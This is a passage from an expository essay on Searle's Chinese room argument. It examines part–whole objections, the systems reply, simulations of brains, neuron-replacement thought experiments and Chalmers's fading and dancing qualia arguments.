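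The survey is less informative about simulated brains. A philosopher who thinks the room does not understand may be thinking of a program like Schank's, and might answer differently if the program copied a brain. Some respondents may also have been thinking of the clerk rather than the whole room. Another question was whether someone would survive if a digital emulation replaced her brain. About 54 per cent chose death and 27 per cent survival, but a person who chose death may think the emulation has a mind and is a different person.

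AI researchers seem more likely than these philosophers to expect machines to have minds. In his draft book *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25 per cent expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100.

Experiments with people who are not philosophers suggest that both dualist intuitions and doubts about machines are common. Matthias Forstmann and Pascal Burgmer reported in 2015 that adults expected an exact physical copy of a person to share fewer of the person's mental properties than of the physical ones. In a 2010 study, Bryce Huebner asked people about humans and robots that had either a brain or a computer in their heads. People were about as willing to say that a robot with a computer believed that 2 + 2 = 4 as that a human did, but less willing to say that it felt pain. Neither study tested whether people with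 stronger dualist beliefs are more likely to deny minds to machines. But Huebner's results suggest that many people, like Block, distinguish between what a machine can think and what it can feel.

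## If no neuron understands, why should it matter that the clerk does not?

No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain knows any Chinese. A neuron just fires if the signals from its neighbours add up to enough. Many of Searle's critics think the clerk is like a neuron, so his ignorance of Chinese is as little evidence about the room as a neuron's is about the speaker. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) lists this among the common objections to his argument. "You are like a single neuron in the brain," the objection says, and the whole room does the understanding.

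This is another form of the parity argument. The brain simulator reply compared the computer's pattern of firings with the speaker's, while this form compares the parts of the two systems. Suppose someone argues about the room like this:

1. The clerk does not understand Chinese, and neither do the rule book, the paper or the pencils.
2. If none of a system's components understands Chinese, the system does not understand it.
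3. So the room does not understand Chinese.

We can then put the speaker's brain through the same steps:

1. No neuron in her brain understands Chinese.
2. If none of a system's components understands Chinese, the system does not understand it.
3. So her brain does not understand Chinese.

Anyone who thinks that she understands Chinese with her brain has to reject this conclusion. No neuron understands Chinese, so the mistake must be in inferring that the whole doesn't understand because none of its parts do. The same inference therefore can't show that the room doesn't understand. This leaves open whether the room does understand, since a heap of bricks, like each brick in it, knows no Chinese.

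Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, would object to saying that brains understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people understand English and that their brains only make this possible. We can accept her correction and keep the argument, because a person can understand English even though none of their organs does.

Searle cannot infer that the room does not understand simply from the fact that the clerk does not, because he compares mental states to the liquidity of water, and that comparison requires wholes to have features that their components lack. He does not think he needs this inference. He says that shuffling symbols gives nobody access to their meanings, and that the room has no more access to them than the clerk does. The question is whether he has a reason for saying this about the whole room that would not apply equally to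 a brain.

### Mills, stadiums and telephones

Leibniz accepted that if no part of his imagined mill perceives, the whole mill doesn't either, so he placed perception in a simple substance, which has no parts. The parity argument therefore has no force against him, because he would have agreed that a brain by itself perceives and understands nothing. It has force against physicalists who find the mill persuasive. Visitors to an enlarged brain would see squirts of neurotransmitter and no understanding, but this doesn't show that the brain understands nothing, since visitors small enough to walk among water molecules would see nothing liquid even though the water is liquid.

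Later writers replaced the machinery with people. In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich, under the name A. Dneprov, published "The Game", a story in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium. For four hours, each student does a small calculation on binary numbers from a neighbour and passes on the result. The next day they learn that together they translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. The hero concludes that even the most perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. But the students would have noticed nothing unusual even if the stadium as a whole had understood the sentence.

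In Block's version, from *Troubles with Functionalism*, the people of China act as neurons. Every citizen has a list of telephone numbers and calls them whenever their own phone rings. Nobody speaks, because only the pattern of calls matters, and it matches the pattern of firings in the brain of someone in pain, for example. Block asked whether it was plausible that the population might collectively be in pain while no individual felt any. He was mainly interested in experience, but the calls could also match the firings in the brain of a woman reading a story.

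Suppose the woman is reading in English. Most of Block's citizens understand Chinese and many know no English, but we can't infer from either fact what the nation as a whole understands. In 1984 the philosopher David Cole used a similar mismatch to reverse the intuition. He imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and knew when its neighbours were dousing it with neurotransmitters. He argued that these neurons would find it implausible that together they could produce someone who understood English. They would be wrong, even if they all thought only in Chinese. Cole concludes that we should not trust a part's intuitions about the whole, and this applies to the clerk, who is also a part.

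Kurzweil's reversal of the Chinese room concerns the meaning of the items manipulated, rather than the components that manipulate them. If no system could understand anything by manipulating meaningless items, human brains could not either, since neurotransmitters are also meaningless. Searle claims that shuffling symbols gives no access to their meanings, so he has to explain why shuffling chemicals does. Kurzweil goes further and says that a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain would certainly know Chinese. The parity between symbols and neurotransmitters does not support this claim, which he believes because he thinks whatever converses like a speaker must understand like one. Searle rejects this test.

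### The clerk who memorises the room

When Searle presented his argument in the late 1970s, he most often heard the systems reply, the objection that the clerk is only one part of a system that also includes his rules, scratch paper and store of symbols.

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993), Copeland argues more cautiously, claiming only that the clerk's failure to understand does not imply the room's. He compares Searle's argument to inferring that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner has never sold any there. The conclusion might be true, but it doesn't follow. Copeland also thinks that Schank's program understands nothing. A later version of his example uses a company's taxable assets in Japan. In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, Damper objects that companies can own things only because the law lets them stand in for people, and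 nothing like this is true of the room. But an example can show that a form of argument is invalid without resembling the room in other ways.

Searle answers the systems reply by having the clerk memorise everything. The clerk learns the rules and the symbols by heart, does all the calculations in his head and leaves the room. He now contains the whole system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. This is a clever answer to the comparison with neurons, because no neuron contains the brain it belongs to. Searle no longer has to argue from a part to the whole. He argues from the whole to a part, and Copeland reconstructs the reasoning roughly like this:

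1. The system that answers in Chinese is part of the clerk.
2. If the clerk does not understand Chinese, no part of him understands it.
3. The clerk does not understand Chinese.
4. So the system does not understand Chinese.

Copeland rejects the second premise, for which Searle gives no argument. Copeland imagines that AI researchers kidnap a man, imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without damaging his other abilities, and connect it to a screen. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of "was" and "will be". The man watches the proofs appear but does not understand them, so part of him can prove the theorems although he cannot. If someone insists that he can prove them because part of him can, then his sincere denial is no evidence that he can't, and the clerk's denial that he understands Chinese would be no evidence either.

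Other examples are less fanciful. Copeland has also suggested that parts of our brains solve tensor equations, a kind of advanced mathematics, when we catch a cricket ball. Roger Sperry's experiments on people with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres suggest that one brain can have two centres of consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both hemispheres show some understanding of language, but usually only one controls speech. So a person's spoken report may leave out something that part of the brain has understood.

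Cole and Block both concluded that the clerk who memorises the system would be more like a case of multiple personality than like a single person who knows no Chinese. Searle's own example supports them. The people outside ask for the clerk's favourite colour, and the Chinese answer is that it is blue, though green is nice too, but the clerk may hate blue. If he has memorised the workings of a particular woman's brain, the answers will describe her tastes, her height and what she ate for breakfast. Cole adds a system that also answers questions in Korean. The Korean answers draw on different memories, and the answers in each language deny any knowledge of the other. The speaker of Chinese and the speaker of Korean could not both be the clerk. So if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person is not the clerk, and we should not expect the clerk to be aware of that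 understanding.

Searle thinks the only reason to believe in this second mind is that a program produces the right answers, and he disputes that this is enough for understanding. Harnad, as Damper reports, calls the second mind an ad hoc speculation. Penrose finds it implausible that the clerk's head could contain understanding that never affects his own awareness. These are reasonable doubts about a program like Schank's, whose answers are the only evidence that it understands. When the clerk memorises a speaker's brain, he also reproduces the organisation of something that we know understands Chinese, which is additional evidence, though it may not be enough.

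In *A Critique of Pure Computation*, Causey tries to rule out the second mind with a comparison to Russian dolls. He supposes that a smaller agent inside the clerk understands Chinese, then applies the Chinese room to this agent, to any agents inside it, and so on until he reaches agents that have no agents inside them. He argues that no one at any level comes to understand Chinese by running a program. But he has to picture each agent as a clerk who follows rules and finds the symbols meaningless. Those who believe in the second mind say that it finds the symbols meaningful, as the Chinese speaker does, so his argument assumes what they dispute.

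### Reasoning from a simulation back to the original

By 1990 many researchers had turned from programs like Schank's to artificial neural networks. A network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Suppose a unit has three connections with weights of 1, 3 and −2. If its neighbours are all active, it receives 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, so with a threshold of 3 it stays off.

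Searle extended his argument to networks by imagining a Chinese gym full of people who speak only English, each acting as part of a network. Copeland suggests that they could pass green tokens to encourage a neighbour and red ones to discourage him. The player acting as our unit would receive four green tokens and two red ones, fall one short of his threshold, and pass nothing on. Searle argues that nobody in the gym knows any Chinese and that the gym has no way to learn what any Chinese word means. Copeland accepts the claim about the players, but says that drawing any conclusion about the gym from it is the same mistake as the one about the room, and even plainer.

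Searle also has an argument that needs only one person. A single clerk can do one after another all the calculations that a network does at once. If he does not understand Chinese just by doing them, Searle says, neither does the network. Copeland's diagnosis is that this argument has an invalid form. If we call the network N, it runs:

1. The clerk simulates N.
2. The clerk does not understand Chinese.
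3. So N does not understand Chinese.

If we cannot infer that a simulated storm is wet because real storms are, we cannot infer that real storms are dry because simulated ones are. The counterexample is even plainer if N is the brain of a Chinese speaker. The clerk simulates her brain without understanding Chinese, but the speaker understands it.

Copeland allows one exception. A sufficiently exact simulation of a computation is itself that computation, just as someone who copies every step of a calculator's long division has done the division. So if a network understood Chinese purely because of what it computed, an exact enough simulation would too. In that case, a failure to understand would count against the network only if the whole simulation failed, not just the clerk.

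This diagnosis is a better defense of brains and neural networks than of strong AI. According to strong AI, anything that runs the right program understands Chinese. So when the clerk runs that program, the whole system of clerk and materials should understand Chinese, and Searle does not have to reason from a simulation back to an original. If the system didn't understand, strong AI would be false, so a believer in strong AI has to say that it does, even though the clerk doesn't. Causey, who otherwise defends Searle, admits that the Chinese room is inconclusive against networks.

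All these examples assume that a clerk could imitate a brain. Searle thinks this follows from the Church–Turing thesis, but Copeland shows in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* that it does not. The thesis is that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can work out anything a person can work out by rote with pencil and paper. It doesn't imply that the behaviour of everything in nature can be worked out this way. In 1938, Alan Turing described machines with an extra basic operation that no ordinary computer could carry out, such as determining whether any given program would eventually stop. If brains had such an operation, no clerk could imitate one by following rules. Nobody has found a physical process that works like this, but whether the brain contains one is an empirical question.

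### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) agree with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, because they think rule-governed programs have the wrong organisation. They disagree with him about networks organised like brains. They say it is irrelevant that nobody in the Chinese gym understands Chinese, since "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does". They would expect the gym to think if it were large enough and copied the connections of a real brain.

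They also argue that Searle's room could not settle the matter even for rule-governed programs. In the 1860s the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An opponent might try to refute him by waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. On Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should contain light, but it stays pitch-black. The opponent concludes that forces alone are never enough for light. The waves are there, but the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for anyone to see them. Similarly, the Chinese room may seem to contain no understanding because we know so little about what meaning is.

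Searle replies that the connection between light and electromagnetic waves is causal, while symbols considered purely as symbols have no physical powers. He says that anyone who appeals instead to the physical powers of the computer handling the symbols has given up strong AI, which treats the hardware as irrelevant. But a program can run only on hardware whose states affect one another in the right way, and Searle's reply does not show that this organisation cannot produce meaning.

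He could give a better reply. Maxwell had evidence that light is electromagnetic, because he calculated from electrical measurements how fast his waves would travel and got a figure close to the speed of light. Functionalists have no comparable result that connects organisation with meaning. The luminous room shows that a room can contain something we fail to notice, but it doesn't show that the Chinese room contains understanding.

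### What might brains have that rooms lack?

Searle could accept all this about parts and wholes and reply that we have independent evidence that brains understand. Each of us has a brain and understands a language, whereas nobody has ever known a roomful of paper to understand anything. Block argued similarly in *Troubles with Functionalism* that although it is puzzling how a brain could have experiences, we know that brains do, so we can set the puzzle aside for them. We have no such knowledge about a nation of people linked by telephone.

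This is a good reason to be surer about brains than about rooms. But it doesn't support the inference from parts to wholes, because it shows that the inference fails for brains. Our lack of evidence that the room understands is also not evidence that it doesn't. Visitors from another planet who knew only their own silicon brains would likewise lack evidence that we understand, and they would be wrong to conclude that we understand nothing. Whether we can be mistaken about our own understanding is a separate question.

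Searle relies more on the brain's causal powers. In the 1990 article he points out how specific the brain's chemistry is. Some kinds of thirst, for example, occur when the peptide angiotensin II causes certain neurons to fire in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. A computer doesn't need such specific materials, and could even be made of beer cans, to use Searle's example.

The chemistry of thirst explains what makes these neurons fire, but not whether the peptide contributes anything to thirst besides the firing. Churchland and Churchland add that a brain has many causal powers that nobody would require of an artificial mind, such as the power to smell bad when it rots, so we have to find out which ones matter. They cite an artificial silicon retina built by the engineer Carver Mead's group. It responded to real light in real time, and its output closely resembled that of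 a cat's retina, though it contained no neurochemicals. This shows that at least some of the nervous system's processing can do without the usual chemistry, though it does not settle whether silicon could support understanding.

Searle also cannot distinguish brains from rooms by saying that the clerk responds only to the shapes of the symbols. A neuron that fires when the speaker reads the word for hamburger responds to the chemicals that reach it, not to hamburgers. Like the clerk, it works without regard to meaning. If brains nevertheless produce meaning because of their chemistry, Searle's argument depends entirely on that chemistry, and the clerk's ignorance adds nothing. The water-pipe example already depends only on our conviction that plumbing cannot understand, not on the clerk's ignorance, and someone unfamiliar with neurons might feel the same about cells that release chemicals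 onto one another.

Searle can also use his point about outside observers to contrast computation with understanding. If nothing is a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it as one, then whether a system computes anything depends on an observer. Whether a woman understands Chinese doesn't depend on an observer, so on this view her understanding cannot consist in computation.

Whether an electronic component computes "and" or "or" can depend on how we read its voltages. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If we read high as 1 and low as 0, it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If we read high as 0 and low as 1, it gives 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes "or". We choose the reading, but we do not choose what the component does or what it would have done if one of the input voltages had been low.

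Chalmers and Block relied on the latter kind of fact when they denied that Searle's wall could be running WordStar. The philosopher John Haugeland adds that symbols require reliable ways of writing and reading them. A computer can store a sentence and retrieve it later, but nobody can do this with the molecules in a wall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block thinks Searle's arguments fail but concedes that they have sharpened our understanding of how computation relates to meaning.

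Searle's worry about meaning remains. He imagines that the bored clerk treats the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window takes them for predictions about the stock market. He concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own. But the woman could also treat the firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as stock market predictions, and the speaker would still understand the story. So the fact that outsiders can read a system's states in many ways does not show that the states have no meaning for the system itself.

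In a related argument, Causey says that only voltages change in a computer's arithmetic circuit, and that the circuit follows the rules of addition no more literally than a falling rock follows the law of gravity. But the neurons of someone adding 7 and 5 also do no more than follow the laws of physics. If that person can still really be adding, we cannot conclude from the circuit's physics alone that the computer is not.

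### How long would one clerk need?

Our intuitions about the clerk come from imagining someone who looks up symbols for an afternoon. A clerk who worked a simulated brain by hand would have a very different job. Churchland and Churchland give the brain 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with an average of more than 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, which makes about 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that each connection carries one signal a second, and that the clerk can turn one valve a second and never rests. To reproduce one second of the brain's activity, he needs

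10<sup>14</sup> connections × 1 signal × 1 second = 10<sup>14</sup> seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so this comes to about 3.2 million years. If we use Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it comes to 32 million years. At that rate, an answer that takes the speaker ten seconds would take the clerk 320 million years.

More clerks would speed up the simulation. With one person for each connection, the gym would need 10<sup>14</sup> people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. A synapse passes on a signal in roughly a thousandth of a second and a person might need a second, so the crowd would run about a thousand times slower than the brain, taking about 17 minutes to simulate one second of the speaker's thought. Most of the single clerk's slowness therefore comes from working alone, not from the kind of organisation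 he is copying.

Dennett doubted that a slow machine could control a body, and he thinks that slowness rules out intelligence too. He argues that a creature is not intelligent, however complex it is, if it cannot work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed in 1989, arguing that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. Maudlin has the better case on understanding. A story does not change while someone reads it, and if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Searle agrees that speed is irrelevant, so he cannot use the clerk's slowness against the simulated brain.

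Even so, slowness may explain why it seems so obvious that the room does not understand. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares Searle's clerk to the man waving the magnet, whose waves are too slow for us to see as light. By Sejnowski's figure, the clerk and the magnet are both too slow by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>. Damper similarly complains that Searle claims to know what it would be like to be the clerk who memorises everything, when the feat is so far beyond human abilities that nobody knows.

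In forty years of work without a break, one clerk would turn about 1.3 billion valves. If each connection in the speaker's brain carries one signal a second, those turns reproduce about 13 millionths of a second of her brain activity, far less time than she takes to read a single character. We would expect him to retire knowing nothing about the hamburger whether or not the system understood the story.

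## What happens to understanding if neurons are replaced or worked by hand?

Several philosophers have tried to make it harder to say that a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese and a clerk with a rule book does not. The two look nothing alike, which makes the distinction seem easy, so these philosophers describe cases in between. If a series of small changes can turn the brain into the simulation, anyone who thinks that only the brain understands has to say at which change the understanding stops, or how it gradually disappears.

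### Haugeland's demon

John Haugeland described such a case in his 1980 commentary on Searle's paper. A thin coating on a Chinese speaker's neurons prevents them from setting one another off. Whenever one neuron would normally have made another fire, a tiny, extremely fast demon inside her head stimulates the second neuron just as the first would have. Her neurons fire in their usual pattern, and she reads and talks as she always did. Haugeland argued that she understands Chinese even though her neurons have lost the right causal powers to the demon, who understands only English.

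Searle agreed that she understands Chinese. He objected only to the claim about her neurons. In his view, they still have the right causal powers and "just need some help from the demon".

One demon could not do this job. If the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> connections and each carries one signal a second, he has 10<sup>−14</sup> seconds for each signal. Even at the speed of light, he could move only about three thousandths of a millimetre in that time. But a separate demon at each connection could do it, and the argument works equally well with many demons.

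Hofstadter and Dennett thought Searle's concession gave away his case. They reprinted his paper in *The Mind's I* (1981) with their own reflections, which compare such thought experiments to the settings of a machine with five knobs. The knobs control what the simulation is made of, how finely it copies the brain, how big it is, what sort of demon runs it and how fast he works. In the Chinese room, a human-sized demon works slowly with paper and symbols, while in Haugeland's case a tiny demon works very fast on neurons.

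In this comparison, the synapses in the woman's brain correspond to the clerk's pieces of paper, and the layout of her brain corresponds to his program, since it determines which synapse the demon stimulates next. In the room, Searle asks the man who does the work whether he understands Chinese, and disregards the Chinese answers. In Haugeland's case, he believes the woman and disregards the demon. Hofstadter and Dennett call this second judgment the systems reply, because it credits the whole system with an understanding that the one doing the work lacks. They then imagine her brain enlarged to the size of the Earth and the demon slowed to a human pace, and see no reason why this should make the systems reply less convincing.

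Searle had already explained in 1980 why he treats the two cases differently. In his view, the demon acts at a low enough level to reproduce the causes of understanding, not merely describe them, and so reproduces understanding too. Searle adds that his own brain would not lack the capacity for consciousness just because someone had to wake him by massaging his head. Because the demon has to intervene every time, a closer comparison is a pacemaker, which triggers each heartbeat while the muscle still pumps the blood.

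This answer is consistent, since the woman has living neurons and the room has only paper. But it means Searle must give up part of his original argument. The demon knows no more Chinese than the clerk does, and Searle thinks the demon's ignorance is no evidence about whether the woman understands Chinese. So he cannot use the clerk's ignorance alone to show that the room does not understand. Hofstadter and Dennett are right about that, but they have not shown that Searle must credit the room with understanding, because even their Earth-sized brain consists of neurons.

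The demon case also raises a problem for Fodor, one of Searle's critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor changed his mind about the room in 1991 and held that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes what follows, with nobody in between. The clerk therefore does not run the program that a speaker's brain runs. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had met. By Fodor's standard, the woman's brain would also stop running that program once the demon took over, yet it seems natural to say that she still understands Chinese.

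*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed further comments in 1982. Steven Savitt returned to Haugeland's case in "Searle's demon and the brain simulator", and Chalmers later listed him among the philosophers who had discussed replacing neurons. Searle answered these critics in "The Chinese room revisited" (1982). By then he was also using a case where surgeons replace a patient's brain with silicon chips, though he did not know who had first thought of it. Replacing neurons goes further than Haugeland's case, which left them in place. If a demon can do the work of the connections, perhaps something else can do the work of the neurons.

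### Pylyshyn's chips and Otto's clerk

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had raised this possibility in his 1980 commentary. He pointed out that, on Searle's view, two systems could work in exactly the same way and still differ in their causal powers. If surgeons replaced more and more of your brain cells with chips that responded to inputs just as the lost cells did, Pylyshyn wrote, you would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". He thought this an astonishing consequence and a reason to reject Searle's view.

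Searle replied that he had never tried to prove that chips could not have intentionality. He thinks experiments would have to settle whether they do. He denies only that they would have it just because they ran the right program. In this reply he corrects Pylyshyn's account of his view, but he does not say what would happen to the patient if the chips lacked the right powers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the clerk in the Chinese room does the work of a single neuron. A disease disables one neuron in a man called Otto, and surgeons install an artificial neuron, a "synron", beside it. When Otto's other neurons stimulate the synron, a light goes on in the Chinese room. The clerk looks up what to do and works some valves and switches, and a radio signal makes the synron release neurotransmitters as the disabled neuron would have. Neither Otto nor the clerk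 knows about this arrangement. The clerk would have to be far quicker than any real person.

Suppose that Otto reads Chinese, and that the disease spreads.

1. The clerk works one synron. Otto has lost one neuron out of about 10<sup>11</sup>. The others receive the same chemicals at the same moments as before, so they fire as before. He behaves as usual and says that he understands what he reads.
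2. The clerk works half of Otto's neurons. Physically this is a big change, because half the brain's living cells have stopped working and much of its activity passes through a distant room. Otto's muscles still receive the same signals, so his behaviour and his reports are the same.
3. The clerk works all of them. Otto's brain contains no working neurons, though nerves still connect it to his eyes, ears and limbs. He still says that he understands Chinese.
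4. The clerk stops signalling from one synron to another, because no living cell needs the chemicals any more. He keeps a written record of what each synron would be doing, and sends out only the signals to Otto's muscles. Otto's behaviour and reports have not changed.
5. The clerk disconnects the body and works from Chinese text that people hand to him. The system can no longer point at a hamburger or eat one, but it gives the same written answers. This is the simulated brain.

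In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers describes a similar series of steps. Demons replace the neurons one by one, and then fewer and fewer demons do all the work, until a single demon is left with his slips of paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers thinks that the demon only helps the system's causal processes along, and that the demon's own state of mind is irrelevant to what the system understands.

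By the third stage, Otto is close to a case Searle considered in 1980, a robot that behaves just like a person and has a brain-simulating computer in its head. Searle says it would be reasonable to credit the robot with understanding until we found out how it worked. But if Otto's friends learned about his first synron, they would hardly decide that he had stopped understanding Chinese. To change their minds at a later stage, they would need a reason, and nothing Otto said or did would give them one.

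### The outcomes that Searle allows

Searle's own version concerns sight and consciousness. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), imagines that your brain is deteriorating and that you are going blind. Doctors put silicon chips into your visual cortex, and to everyone's surprise you can see again. The deterioration continues, and so do the operations, until you have only chips in your skull and can hear them rattle when you shake your head. He describes three things that might happen:

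- **Your mind survives.** The chips have the same causal powers as the neurons, and you keep all your thoughts, experiences and memories.
- **Your mind shrinks while your behaviour stays the same.** When the doctors hold up a red object, you want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say that you see a red object. In the end you have no conscious life, and nobody else can tell.
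- **Your mind survives but you lose control of your body.** You hear the doctors say that you are brain dead, and you cannot move to correct them. Searle compares this to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can leave patients completely paralysed but fully conscious.

Searle thinks we cannot rule out any of these outcomes by reasoning alone. He uses them to argue that a mind can exist without the usual behaviour, and the behaviour without a mind. He does not expect the first outcome, because he considers it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. Two years earlier he had written only that a thinking machine made of silicon chips might turn out to be impossible, "but we certainly do not know that yet", and he had no new experiment to justify the stronger claim.

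Searle's third outcome, paralysis, cannot happen to Otto or to Pylyshyn's patient. If each replacement has the same effects as the neuron it replaces, the muscles still receive their usual signals. In these cases, either the mind survives or it disappears while behaviour stays the same.

It is hard to see how anyone could find out which of these had happened. Searle suggests that neuroscientists might discover what causes consciousness by looking for some feature *x* of the brain such that people lose consciousness whenever *x* is removed and regain it whenever *x* is restored. If snakes had *x* and mites lacked it, we could reasonably infer that snakes are conscious and mites are not. But this method relies on being able to tell when a human patient has lost consciousness. If surgeons replaced *x* with a synron that had the same effects, the patient would go on talking, and the experimenters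 would record him as conscious whether or not he was.

### Fading qualia

Small steps do not by themselves show that the two ends of a series are alike. Suppose someone replaces the atoms of a gold coin with lead atoms, one at a time, and keeps its shape. Nobody would notice any single replacement, but the coin ends up as lead. Similarly, Otto keeps his organisation but loses his neurons, and the small steps do not show which of the two his understanding depends on.

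Chalmers tries to do better by asking what the middle of the series would be like for the patient. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, is writing about qualia, the felt qualities of experiences such as the redness of red or the painfulness of a headache. He wants to show that two systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, provided that we describe their organisation finely enough to settle how each system would behave. In brains he expects that the level of neurons is fine enough. The argument goes like this:

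1. Suppose that a robot has the same organisation as Chalmers but has chips where he has neurons, and that it has no experiences.
2. A series of cases leads from Chalmers to the robot. Each differs from the last by a single neuron, and all of them have the same organisation.
3. So somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes at one step or fades away over many.
4. It is implausible that it vanishes at one step.
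5. If it fades, there is someone in the middle of the series, called Joe, whose experiences are faint but who is sure that they are vivid.
6. It is implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about his own experiences.
7. So the robot probably does have experiences.

In support of the fourth step, Chalmers says that if a single neuron could determine whether someone has experience, we could switch that experience on and off by swapping the neuron with a chip. We could then replace parts of the neuron in the same way, until the change depended on a few molecules. In some physical systems a small change does have large effects, but an intermediate change then has intermediate effects. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law with a sudden break of this kind.

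To support the sixth step, Chalmers imagines himself at a noisy basketball game with a throbbing headache. Joe is at the same game and says the same things. He exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink, and he complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. Joe also says he has a throbbing headache, but he feels only a slight twinge. He is not confused, distracted or ill in any ordinary sense, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing and can never find out.

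Chalmers does not claim to have proved his conclusion. He accepts that Joe is conceivable and, as a property dualist, thinks that the robot without experiences is conceivable too. He argues only that neither is likely to exist given the laws of nature in our world. He calls the resulting view "a sort of nonreductive functionalism" because it holds that organisation determines experience but is not the same thing as experience.

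### Dancing qualia

Chalmers considers a second argument more powerful. With it, he also tries to rule out a robot whose experiences differ in kind from ours. Suppose the robot has the same organisation as Chalmers but sees blue where he sees red.

Surgeons could turn his brain into the robot's in ten steps, replacing a tenth of it at each step. Red and blue are more than ten barely distinguishable shades apart, so at least one step must change the colour by an amount people could normally notice. Suppose that, just before that step, the surgeons install the new silicon circuit next to the neurons it is due to replace, and connect both to a switch that controls whether the neurons or the chips do the work.

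While Chalmers looks at a red apple, someone flips the switch back and forth, and the colour he experiences changes each time. But the circuits have the same effects on the rest of his brain, so he does not say that anything has changed, and he has no thought of a change that makes any difference to how his brain works. He notices nothing, even though he is paying full attention. Chalmers finds this harder to believe than Joe's mistake, and concludes that the chips must produce the same colour experience as the neurons.

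### From experience to understanding

Both arguments are about consciousness. Someone might accept them and still deny that Otto understands Chinese at the end, because a conscious being need not understand any particular language. We need another premise to reach a conclusion about understanding.

When you hear a sentence in a language you know, you usually experience it as meaningful. If Chalmers is right, then even when the clerk is working all his neurons, Otto still hears words as meaningful, remembers his first hamburger when someone mentions one, and feels puzzled when a story makes no sense. Anyone who says that he nevertheless understands nothing must think that understanding requires something besides the right organisation and the right experiences. It might require a certain history, for example, but Otto has that too. Searle can still insist that the right material is necessary,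 but he could no longer say that it matters because it makes us conscious.

We can also imagine a Joe who is losing his understanding. Halfway through the series, he understands Chinese words only dimly but is certain that he understands them as well as ever. Many of us make a similar mistake when we think we know how a zip works, until someone asks us to explain it. But Joe can explain every word, translate it, correct other people's use of it and draw inferences from sentences that contain it. It is easier to imagine that he sees pink where he used to see red than to say what he no longer understands about the word for hamburger. So the argument looks stronger for understanding than for experience, provided that understanding does not require experience. If it does, the argument about understanding adds nothing to the argument about experience.

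Someone who denies that Joe still understands will answer that his explanations are just more words he doesn't understand. This is consistent, but it only repeats the claim that using words correctly is never enough for understanding, without identifying anything Joe has lost.

### Could someone fail to notice?

People can be badly wrong about their own experience. In a rare condition called Anton syndrome, patients who have gone blind after brain damage insist that they can see, and they describe things that are not there. Chalmers limits his claim to people with no such malfunction, which excludes these patients because they walk into furniture, while Joe does not. But someone who thinks that experience needs neurons will say that Joe has severe brain damage and that the chips prevent any sign of it from showing.

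Schwitzgebel objects that the argument is unlikely to persuade the people it is aimed at. They doubt that a being made of silicon is conscious, so they have no reason to trust what a partly silicon being appears to report about its experiences. By stipulation, Joe would say the same things whether or not his experiences had faded. His remaining neurons fire as they always did, so nothing in them could count as noticing a change.

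Chalmers can reply that his argument doesn't depend on trusting what Joe says. He argues that it would be strange for a rational person to be so wrong about his own experience, when in all the cases we know such beliefs are roughly right. This is a reasonable point, but all those cases involve brains made of neurons, and we have no record of how reliably partly silicon people judge their own experiences. The argument shows that denying that chips can support experience has an implausible consequence, but Searle had already accepted that consequence when he allowed that a mind might shrink while behaviour stayed the same.

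Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that consciousness need not either vanish suddenly or fade gradually as neurons are replaced. He assumes that it can be vague whether something is conscious, and that the neural activity behind consciousness works as a whole. If the players in an orchestra leave one at a time, it eventually becomes unclear whether those left on stage are an orchestra, but they never become a faint orchestra. In the same way, it might become unclear whether a patient is conscious at all, without his ever clearly having dim experiences that he takes for vivid ones, as Joe does. This avoids both outcomes that Chalmers finds implausible, though it depends on assumptions about the brain that might be false.

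### What a replacement neuron would have to do

All these cases assume that a chip could have the same effects as a neuron. Philosophers usually describe a neuron's job as receiving and passing on signals, but neurons do many other things. Rosa Cao argued in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of. On her view, very different materials are much less likely to be able to do the same job than Putnam supposed in the 1960s, given what neuroscientists have since learned about neurons.

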